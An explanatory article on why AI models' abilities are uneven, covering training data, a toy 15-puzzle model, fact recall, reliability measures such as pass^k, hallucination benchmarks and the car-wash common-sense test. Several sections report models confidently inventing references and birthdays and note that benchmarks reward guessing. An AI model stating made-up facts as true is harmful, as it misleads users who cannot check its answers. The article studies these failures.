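# How gaps in AI systems' knowledge of the world affect which tasks they can do reliably

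## What models learn from, what people learn from, and what counts as reliable

A large language model is a computer program that produces text and code. It gets nearly all of its abilities from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. These models now do a great deal of skilled work, but they still make mistakes that a child would not. Researchers call this pattern "jagged" because a line around the things a model can do has sharp points and deep notches where one would expect a smooth curve. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also uses the term in the title of her Yale Review essay, *Jagged Intelligence*.

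AI systems' abilities are uneven partly because of gaps in their world knowledge, meaning what a system or a person knows about how things are and how they behave, whether or not anybody can put it into words. People gain this knowledge by living, while models gain it from training data, which includes text, images, video, recordings of actions and practice tasks. Where the data is thin or has the wrong form, a model may lack knowledge that all its users take for granted. A model can also fail to recall a fact it has learned, misread a picture or make a mistake in a long calculation, and those faults need different remedies.

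### Pretraining, parameters and context

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in its data. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, to make the token that did follow more probable. After enough rounds, the parameters hold grammar, spelling and a good deal about the world, because all of these improve predictions. Information about melting, for instance, helps predict how "She left the ice cream on the radiator and it" continues. This knowledge is not stored as a list of facts that an engineer could open and check.

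The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger one has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are used to process any one token, and it was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. Most of this material is web pages, computer code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers. The company filtered out web pages that software had generated from templates, and it built a larger multilingual collection than before to capture more of the rarely recorded knowledge of different cultures. Kimi (2026) presented its K3 as the first open model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Even a model that large can store only a limited amount of information, which matters most for facts that rarely appear in the training data.

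After pretraining, a model continues text well but follows instructions badly, so developers train it further. They first give it examples of good answers to imitate. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at practice tasks, a person or a scoring program rates them, and training makes the better-rated behaviour more likely. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, and then trained a single model to match all of them. Reinforcement learning can teach things that no document contains, but only if a person or program can score the attempts. It is easier to score whether a program passes its tests than whether a kitchen is clean enough.

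After training ends, a model's parameters don't change during ordinary use. Any other knowledge it needs has to be in its context, which is the text and images it receives with a request. DeepSeek's models accept up to a million tokens of context, about as much text as several long books. The newest training data for the language model in *Motif 3* (2026) is from March 2026, so that model can use information about an event in April only if a user types it in or the model looks it up, which is called retrieval. A missing fact is therefore easy to supply if someone has written it down and the model finds the right page, but know-how is harder to supply this way.

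### A model that can do only the hard puzzles

Outsiders can't trace a commercial model's error back to its training data because the model is too large and its maker too secretive. A toy model avoids both problems. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (2026), the science writer Aatish Bhatia trained one from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame with one empty square until the numbers are in order.

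Bhatia turned the game into a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the gap, and a full stop. Each sentence starts with 16 symbols describing the starting board, followed by one symbol per move, naming the tile that slides, and a full stop to mark the finish. He generated a million random boards, solved each with a conventional algorithm, and used the resulting sentences as training data. The model was a small relative of the ones behind ChatGPT, with no prior training, and was trained only to predict the next symbol.

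Before training, most of the model's moves were physically impossible. Afterwards it solved 99.9 per cent of random boards. On 3,000 test boards, it reproduced the teacher's sequence of moves 2,996 times. Of the other four, it solved two by a different route and failed two. Memorization can't explain this, because the test boards were new and the million training boards are a tiny fraction of the puzzle's more than ten trillion arrangements. By any ordinary standard, the model had learned how to solve the puzzle.

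Then Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from being solved. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that was blocked. He gave it a board that was already solved, where the right answer is to stop immediately, and it lost again. The model had assigned even its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 per cent.

The cause is how he drew the boards. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million lies within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million most likely had none. Every one of the million solutions passes through a board one move from the end, but the training data included such boards only as steps in a solution, not as starting positions. The model's skill with them did not carry over when the test presented them as starting positions.

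Bhatia observes that people show the opposite pattern of failure. A person who can solve a badly scrambled board can certainly make the last move, so for people, success on the hard case is good evidence of success on the easy one, but it was no evidence for this model.

This result may not generalize to commercial models. The model was tiny and trained on a very narrow range of data, whereas a commercial model sees millions of kinds of text. Adding a handful of easy boards to the training data would probably have fixed the fault, but someone would have to think of adding them. The score of 99.9 per cent on a random sample didn't reveal that need, because the sample contained almost none of the cases that failed.

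### Facts, know-how and familiarity

The puzzle model's knowledge was a kind of know-how, which is worth distinguishing from knowledge of facts and from familiarity through the senses. A sentence can fully convey the fact that a bicycle has two wheels. Riding one is know-how. Most people who can ride can't explain how they stay upright, and a reader who memorised the best explanation would still fall off. Knowing what it is like when the front wheel slides on wet leaves is familiarity through the senses, which a person gets by being there.

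In 1966, the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote, "We can know more than we can tell." His examples were a driver's skill, which studying the theory of the motorcar cannot replace, and a person's knowledge of their own body, which differs from knowing its physiology. Knowledge that people use but cannot fully state is now called tacit knowledge. It includes both physical balance and an experienced editor's sense that a draft is not ready.

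In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor explained why computers had taken over some jobs and not others. Conventional software requires a programmer to spell out every rule, but people follow many rules they can't state, which Autor calls Polanyi's paradox. Computers therefore took over work with explicit rules early, such as keeping accounts, while people kept the work whose rules they couldn't state. Autor judged the obstacles to automating tasks that need adaptability, common sense and creativity to be immense. He also noted that computer scientists were trying to get around the paradox by having machines learn from human examples and so infer the rules that people apply without understanding them.

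Language models learn tacit rules from examples, at enormous scale. They write decent paragraphs even though nobody wrote down for them what makes a paragraph read well. Creativity, at least in writing, has turned out to be less of a barrier than it looked in 2014. But learning from examples works only when the examples contain evidence of the tacit rule. Good prose contains plenty of evidence of its author's judgement, while text contains hardly any evidence of the grip that opens a stuck jar without breaking it.

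Three properties of training data therefore affect what a model can learn. Volume is how much data covers a topic. Type is the form the data takes, such as prose, photographs, video, records of movements or scored practice. Grounding is whether the data is tied to perception and action or only to other words. In the puzzle experiment, the volume was ample for scrambled boards and zero for boards that start near the solution. The type was a string of symbols in a fixed layout. The data had no grounding, since the model never saw a frame or pushed a tile and encountered "7" only as a mark that tended to occur near certain other marks. It still learned which tiles can slide on a scrambled board, so a lack of grounding does not rule out competence, at least in a world as small and completely described as this one. The experiment does not settle how far this holds for settings such as kitchens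 and streets.

### How much language a child hears

People need far less language than models do. Michael Frank's *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) estimates that a child hears about 100,000 to a million words a month, depending mostly on how much the people around them talk. For a twenty-year-old who reads two or three books a week, the paper's rough upper limit is 400 million words in a lifetime. Training sets at the time ranged from about 500 billion to 3.6 trillion tokens, which Frank found to be a thousand to a hundred thousand times more language than a person receives.

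Training sets have grown about tenfold since then. DeepSeek trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens, near the upper end of the sizes that developers of open models have published in 2026. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run of about 12 trillion tokens, nearer the lower end.

| Learner | Language received | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Child, in one year | 1.2 to 12 million words | Frank |
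| Five-year-old, in total | 6 to 60 million words | Frank |
| Twenty-year-old, in total | 30 to 400 million words | Frank |
| GPT-3, a model from 2020 | 500 billion tokens | Frank |
| Solar Open 2, 2026 | about 12 trillion tokens | *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* |
| Motif 3, 2026 | 12.5 trillion tokens | *Motif 3* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 | 33 trillion tokens | *DeepSeek-V4* |

Tokens are somewhat shorter than words, and the count depends on how a developer's software splits the text. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens, for example, would be more than 15 trillion under the schemes that several other models use. These differences are small compared with the gap between models and children. A child in a talkative home would need between two and three million years to hear as much language as DeepSeek's model processed. The model processed somewhere between half a million and five million times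 as much as a five-year-old has heard. The upper end of that range exceeds the estimate in *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models* (Frank, 2025), published two years after Frank's first estimate, that the gap is at least three or four orders of magnitude and sometimes six.

People also have an advantage over models, though it is harder to put in numbers. In a 2021 chapter for the OECD, Cheke, Halina and Crosby point out that a grandmaster at the chess world championship can also make a coffee, find the bathroom and work the lights in a hotel room. At around twelve months, when a child has heard 12 million words at most, it begins to search for a toy that has moved out of sight. A cat, which has no language, will wait at the entrance of a tunnel or go round to the other end after seeing a mouse run in. Knowledge of this sort comes from looking, reaching and moving about, which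 a word count leaves out. Counting sensory data in bytes would give quite a different comparison.

Frank offers three explanations for how children manage on so little language, and allows that all of them may be true. Evolution may have given infants some understanding of objects, other agents and events before they learn anything. Children's senses also give them a great deal of experience that connects words to things. And much of the language children hear comes in exchanges they take part in, often simplified for them by adults. Frank thinks training on human feedback, a limited form of such exchange, probably accounts for ChatGPT's success in conversation.

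If the senses explain most of the gap, video and robot data should close much of it. If evolution explains most of it, more data of any kind may be a slow substitute for a head start that models don't have. Nobody has yet cleanly separated the two explanations. Part of the apparent gap may also come from the tests, since psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of help while developers give models hard ones. Some evidence also suggests that the amount of data isn't all that matters. Small models that learned from machine-written stories in a child's vocabulary showed, in Frank's words, "surprising competence".

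It is mostly impossible to know what was in a model's training data, which makes it hard to say that the model failed because the data lacked something. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 models and groups of models, all with downloadable parameters, against a fixed list of requirements. Thirty-seven met the requirement on the size of the training set, but only three adequately described its mix of subjects, and two its mix of languages. None adequately reported how far the training data overlapped with the tests that the developers used to advertise the model. So developers usually publish the total amount of training data but not the amount on any particular subject. Explanations of a failure by missing data are therefore mostly inferences from the pattern of errors, and the good ones come from experiments like Bhatia's, in which the experimenter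 controlled the data.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds over repeated attempts and small variations of a task, as opposed to whether it can ever succeed. Language models give different answers on different runs, partly because the software picks at random among probable tokens, so one success is weak evidence of reliability.

Researchers use two similarly named measures. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work where a failed attempt does no harm and a successful one is easy to recognise, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which models act as customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for work where each attempt serves a different customer.

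Suppose a model tries the same task eight times and succeeds six times. The eight attempts form 28 possible pairs. Both attempts succeeded in 15 of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 54 per cent. Both failed in only one, so the estimate of pass@2 is 27/28, or 96 per cent. In general, with c successes in n attempts and C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k) and that of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this calculation assumes one attempt does not affect the next. For example, an agent that has cancelled a booking needs a fresh copy of it before trying again.

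In current models, the two measures can differ widely. On the auditing tasks of *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69 per cent on a single attempt, 87 per cent at least once in eight attempts, and 44 per cent all eight times. If it had had the same 69 per cent chance on every task, it would have passed nearly all of them at least once, but only about 5 per cent all eight times. Its chance of passing must therefore vary a great deal from task to task. The model was dependable on 44 per cent of the tasks, never succeeded on 13 per cent, and had mixed results on the remaining 43 per cent.

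This is also why one can't calculate pass^k from an overall success rate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) requires computing it for each task before averaging. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the mathematical reason. When attempts share a cause of success or failure, the chance that all of them succeed is at least as high as the product of their individual chances, and usually higher. A complete gap in knowledge is one such shared cause, and it should show up mainly as tasks that fail every time. An intermediate success rate on a single task suggests another cause, such as unreliable recall or an execution error. This inference is loose, because a task with a faulty answer key also fails every time.

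Two models with similar average scores can differ in how consistently they pass the same tasks. On the same auditing tasks, Kimi K3 passed 29 per cent on a single attempt and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from Google, passed 28 per cent. But Gemini passed 18 per cent of the tasks on all eight attempts, while Kimi passed almost none that consistently. An employer could give Gemini a fixed list of jobs and keep the rest for people, but someone would have to check everything Kimi did.

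Small changes in wording also matter. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models five times each on two sets of tasks, one of general assistance and one of customer service. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions and with deliberate faults in the software tools. Most of the models coped well with the faulty tools, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded, much as "I want to cancel my subscription" might become "please end my plan". Over 18 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little. The newest of those models date from late 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the auditing figures suggest that there is still a gap between what models can do and what they do every time. The paper also counts predictability (whether a system's stated confidence matches its results)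 and safety (how much damage its failures do) as parts of reliability. The puzzle model would have scored badly on predictability, since it was over 97 per cent sure of its first wrong moves on the easiest boards.

Long tasks make all of this worse, because errors compound. If a task has 50 steps, each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time, and a single failure ruins the whole task, a system would finish only about 36 per cent of such tasks (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). At 99 per cent per step it would finish about 61 per cent, and to finish 95 per cent it would need about 99.9 per cent per step.

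The calculation assumes that steps are independent and that mistakes are final, but real work often breaks both assumptions. Steps that rely on the same piece of knowledge tend to succeed or fail together, so more runs finish without an error than the calculation predicts. An agent that notices a mistake can also often correct it, as when a programming agent gets an error message and tries again, though some mistakes, such as a robot dropping an egg, can't be undone.

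## Recalling little-known facts

Answering a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" takes a single step, so errors can't compound, and it requires no vision or physical action. The question, the answer and the training data are all text, so facts differ mainly in how often they appear in that data. A great many web pages mention Dante and Florence together, while perhaps one gives the birthplace of the man who founded a village museum. Facts like his birthplace make up the long tail. Each appears rarely, but there are so many that people constantly ask about one or another. Driving also has a long tail, made up of rare events on the road.

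### How often a fact has to appear

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested models whose developers had published the training data. For each quiz question, the researchers counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. This was a rough measure of how many documents were relevant, since in a sample of 300 of them, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained some of it. Even so, accuracy rose strongly with the count. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when the count was about ten and over 55 per cent when it was about 10,000.

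Obscure questions do not seem to be inherently harder, since people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. To test the cause directly, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had had many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had had few, because the first model couldn't answer those either.

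Kandpal and colleagues calculated from the trend across BLOOM models of different sizes that a model would need 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is about 600,000 times as many as DeepSeek's larger model has today. They also doubted that more data would help much, because five training sets from different sources were similar in which facts they covered heavily and which they covered thinly.

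### How much a model can store

Real training data is too messy to show exactly how much a model retains, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The researchers chose these details at random, so they knew how much information the biographies contained and could calculate from a model's performance how much it must have stored.

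The study measured information in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and two bits settle a choice among four. Models of many sizes and designs stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared 100 times, the standard design stored about one bit per parameter.

By this rule, a model with seven billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. A birth date in the biographies is one of 67,200 possibilities (12 months, 28 days and 200 years), which takes about 16 bits to record. With the other details, including the choice of "he" or "she" but not the name, each biography takes about 48 bits. The model could store about 290 million biographies after 1,000 exposures to each, or half as many after 100. At around 50 words per biography, the 1,000 exposures would total about 15 trillion words, roughly half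 the length of DeepSeek's training set.

Recall therefore seems to be limited more by how often a model is trained on each fact than by how much it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, and DeepSeek's larger model would have room for about 200 times as much. But real models also use their parameters for other things, and real training data contains a lot of text with no facts worth keeping. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Even 1,000 exposures to each fact did not quite make up for the loss. Putting a special marker, much like a website's name, at the start of every useful passage cut the loss from twentyfold to twofold.

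### A formula for recall

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put model size and volume of data into a single formula. "Confabulation" is another word for hallucination, a false statement that a model gives as fact where it should have said it did not know. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from energy, with 8.6 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked the 8,913 references that came back against scholarly databases, comparing title, authors, year, journal and identifier. A language model judged whether each reference was relevant to the topic. Multiplying the two results gives a quality score between 0 and 1, which the researchers modelled as:

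quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of published works on the topic, which stands in for the unknown amount of training data about it. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted the formula to the 16 models that use all their parameters for every token, and got α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19.

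With these slopes one can compare a tenfold larger model with tenfold more literature on a topic. Either change adds 1 to a logarithm, so the larger model adds 1.48 inside the brackets and the extra literature adds 0.46. The effect on quality depends on the starting point:

| Starting quality | Model ten times larger | Ten times more literature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
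| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Matching the effect of a tenfold larger model would take well over a thousand times more literature. But topics vary in literature much more than models vary in size. In the fit, the largest topic had about 270,000 times as many works as the smallest, while the largest model had 405 times as many parameters as the smallest. Across those ranges, literature changes the value inside the brackets by 2.5 and model size changes it by 3.9, so their effects are much closer than the slopes suggest.

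The curve is flat at the bottom, then rises, then levels off. Models at the bottom produce references by filling in a template. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B produced nine references on political science, eight of which were the same 1971 book with different publication years. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and included a "Smith" in all 24 topics.

On the ramp, quality rises steadily with the logarithms of model size and the amount of literature on a topic, and many errors are partly right, such as a real paper cited with the wrong year. Within the Llama family, the share of references that were fully correct rose from 30 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 63 per cent at 70 billion and 72 per cent at 405 billion. The larger models also recalled less-cited papers. Among the real papers recalled, the median citation count was about 2,400 for the 8-billion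 model and about 800 for the 405-billion model.

Extra size adds little once a model's score is near the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81. DeepSeek's larger model had the highest average, 0.85, but its scores ranged from 0.90 on climate change to 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the dropout score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, still about 20 times the size of DeepSeek's model.

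The formula explains 60 per cent of the variation across 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone explains 42 per cent, and the amount of literature on the topic adds another 18. Within a single family of models, the formula explains 74 to 94 per cent, so much of the remaining variation probably comes from differences in how developers train their models. Smith and colleagues suggest that facts overlap inside a network, so that a frequent fact gives a stronger signal and a larger network has less interference, but they say other explanations could fit the data.

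The study is also correlational, and its request for ten references is harder to meet on smaller topics. Ten references on rural school dropout would be nearly a third of everything published on it, whereas any ten of the 8.6 million works on energy would do. This may explain some of the apparent effect of the amount of literature. Because one author co-founded the service used to check references, the other four tested it against human judgement, and it passed no fabricated references as real.

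### Stored but out of reach

An invented reference doesn't show whether the model never stored the real paper or stored it and failed to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called WikiProfile to separate encoding (the fact is somewhere in the parameters) from recall (the model can produce it when asked). The test contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One might be that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

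To test encoding, the researchers gave a model the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as encoded if the model got more than half of its gradable answers right on either task. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two followed the direction of the original text (where did Oasis first play?) and two reversed it (which band first played at the Boardwalk?). A model had to pass all four to count as knowing the fact.

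The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent when they had to answer immediately. Extended reasoning, in which a model generates intermediate text before its answer, recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall immediately. It recovered at most 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that it mostly helps models find stored answers rather than work them out.

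Rarity affected recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5 per cent from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 per cent of the rare ones and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones.

The reverse questions test for the "reversal curse", a fault in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't answer a question that starts from B. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of encoded facts on direct questions and 74 per cent on reverse ones. In multiple-choice form, though, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models. The models had evidently stored the link in a form that let them recognise the answer but not always produce it. Extended reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2.

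Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from how the study defines them. A model encodes a fact if it succeeds on either of two heavily prompted tasks, but recalls it only if it succeeds on all four questions, so a fact that it can produce in only one direction counts as a recall failure. The passage may also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. Even so, the results suggest that Kandpal and colleagues' forecast of 10^18 parameters was far too pessimistic for facts in Wikipedia. Size still matters a great deal for small models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of encoding failures fell from 85 per cent at one billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion.

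### Whether the two results conflict

Smith and colleagues found that recalling little-known references would require far larger models, while Calderon and colleagues found that the best models have already encoded nearly all the Wikipedia facts on their test. The choice of models can't explain the difference, because some models appear in both studies. GPT-5 had encoded at least 95 per cent of the Wikipedia facts but scored 0.76 on references. Gemma 3 27B had encoded roughly three-quarters of the facts but scored only 0.22 on references.

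Training data explains much of the difference in how well AI systems recall little-known facts. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia when they choose this data, so even a fact from a little-visited page probably appears a fair number of times during training, while the details of a minor paper on rural schools may appear only a handful of times.

The tasks also differ, as Smith and colleagues asked for references without providing a supporting passage. They did not test what the models had encoded, so some of the invented references may be recall failures too. If so, extended reasoning should have helped, but the evidence is mixed. It raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.05 to 0.11, while the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters did worse with it.

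*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on a wider range of facts, using 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. A model with half a billion parameters can answer the easiest questions. The hardest include questions about computer scientists whose work few people have cited. Among 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the average score. Extended reasoning added an average of 2.3 points across 30 models. These gains were largest at medium difficulty and disappeared in the hardest tier.

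This is roughly what one would expect if both studies are right. Models recall well-known facts immediately, moderately obscure ones are in the parameters but harder to retrieve, and the most obscure are mostly missing. The middle group can be large. On the sixth tier, extended reasoning raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's larger model from 16.5 to 46.4 per cent.

Part of the link Li finds between model size and knowledge comes from his method. He sorted questions into tiers according to which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. He also gave no credit for "I don't know". Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5 per cent in version 4.6 to 61.9 per cent in version 4.8, which Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals.

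His most useful finding may be that newer models don't recall more facts than older ones of the same size. Small models have become much better at reasoning, and if their factual recall had improved at the same pace, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 15 points a year between late 2023 and mid-2026. They rose by about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better training can fit a general method for solving equations into fewer parameters, but a particular museum's founding year can't be worked out from a general rule. A small, cheap model is therefore likely to reason well but recall few little-known facts.

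### Why models guess

Gaps in knowledge would do much less harm if models always answered "I don't know" when they didn't know something. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A birthday is an arbitrary fact, meaning that it cannot be inferred from anything else in the data. Suppose that a training set contains many statements of people's birthdays and that 20 per cent of them concern somebody whose birthday is stated only once. If so many birthdays appear just once, many others must be absent by chance. Alan Turing estimated that the probability that the next item will be new equals the share of items seen exactly once, and Kalai and colleagues build on this estimate. About a fifth of the birthday statements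 in further text of the same kind would therefore concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training set.

Pretraining pushes a model to produce text with the same statistics as its data. It will therefore state birthdays for unfamiliar people about as often as real text does, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. The facts seen once do not themselves cause the errors. They indicate how many facts the model has never seen. The theorem says that, with at least 99 per cent probability:

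error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of statements that appear once, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training statements, and δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the data. With 100 million statements and s at 20 per cent, the error rate is at least 18 per cent minus δ. *Innovation* (2026) gives a simpler version in which, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model's hallucination rate is roughly the probability of meeting a statement that was not in its training data.

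The theorem concerns models straight after pretraining, and further training can teach them to decline to answer when unsure. Kalai and colleagues think the way developers test models makes this too rare. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score. They propose telling the model how sure it should be to give an answer, and setting the penalty for errors to match. For a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer would lose nine points and a right one would gain one.

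Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, also penalise wrong answers. Their test had 6,000 difficult questions at launch, in fields such as law, health and software, and instructs models to answer only when confident. A grader sorts the answers into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a), which gives three measures:

- Accuracy is c/(c + p + i + a), the share of all questions that the model gets right.
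- Hallucination rate is i/(p + i + a), the share of the questions it does not get right on which it gives a wrong answer.
- Net score is 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a), which is zero when right and wrong answers balance.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. A model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong therefore has a rate of 100 per cent.

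In November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39 per cent, and only three models had a net score above zero, the best being 4.8. Scores have risen a lot since then, even though Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) dropped questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 now has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54 against Fable's 46. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent.

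The published figures imply that Fable answers about 68 in 100 questions correctly and 22 wrongly, while Carbon answers about 59 correctly and only 5 wrongly. The hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly, is nearly 70 per cent for Fable and 11 per cent for Carbon. Fable's nine extra correct answers may be worth the 17 or so extra wrong ones for a researcher who checks everything, but may not be for somebody who can't.

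A model can know more without being more cautious. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than its predecessor, Fable 5, but that its hallucination rate had risen from 63.6 to 72.6 per cent, so the two models' net scores were level.

### Looking the answer up

Retrieval turns a memory task into a search and reading task. Google's FACTS benchmark has one part that models must answer from memory and another for which they can search the web. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores for three models from 2025:

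| Model | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

Search reduced the gap between the best and worst of these models from 46 points to 11. The comparison is rough, because the memory questions require only single facts, while the search questions also test whether a model can combine what it finds. Even with search, the models failed on 16 to 27 per cent of the questions.

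Rare facts are harder to find as well as harder to recall. Kandpal and colleagues gave older models three Wikipedia paragraphs selected by a keyword search. The search worked somewhat better for common facts, but accuracy improved most on rare ones. When the researchers supplied the right passage directly, questions about rare facts became easier than questions about common ones.

Models also need stored knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a question before it can write a sensible query. A model that is sure of a wrong answer may not search at all. Web search also can't find facts that no public source contains, such as one firm's unwritten rule about discounts.

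A model has no training data about anything that happens after its training cutoff, the date of its newest training data, however important the event. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the cutoff for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is May 2026. Events shortly before the cutoff may also be poorly covered, since people have had little time to write about them. AA-Omniscience provides little evidence about this problem, because fewer than 2 per cent of its questions at launch concerned facts that first became public in 2025.

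*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) calls facts from after the training cutoff the "New Tail" and notes that models often give outdated information when asked about them. These errors may be harder to prevent than errors about obscure facts. When a model is asked about an obscure researcher, its weak evidence is a clue that it should say it doesn't know. But if it is asked who runs a company whose well-known chief executive resigned last week, it strongly remembers the old answer, and nothing in its parameters indicates that the answer is out of date. The model therefore needs to search whenever an answer could have changed, even if it would answer confidently from memory.

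## Answering questions that depend on unwritten common sense

People rarely write down common sense, the knowledge of everyday life that they assume everyone shares, such as the fact that a car has to be at the car wash to get washed. In February 2026, this fact became a famous example of a gap in AI systems' common sense. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a social media user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and all four recommended walking.

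### The car-wash test

Four days after that post, Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, published a larger trial for Opper, a company that gives its customers access to many models through one service. Each model received the question with no other instructions, had to choose "walk" or "drive", and had to give its reasoning. On a single run, 42 of the 53 models chose to walk. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times:

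| Right answers in ten runs | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
| 8 | 2 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, every Llama and Mistral model |

Nearly all the wrong answers recommended walking because 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Some models came close to the right answer but still recommended walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, noted that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, correctly recommended driving in the initial single run, but for a bizarre reason. It argued that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In ten further runs, it made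 the same argument but recommended walking every time.

Many readers objected that people would fail too, so the company Rapidata gave about 10,000 people the same question and two options, and 71.5 per cent chose to drive. Seven of the models did better and 46 did worse (Wunderlich gives 48 in the text but 46 in the table of results).

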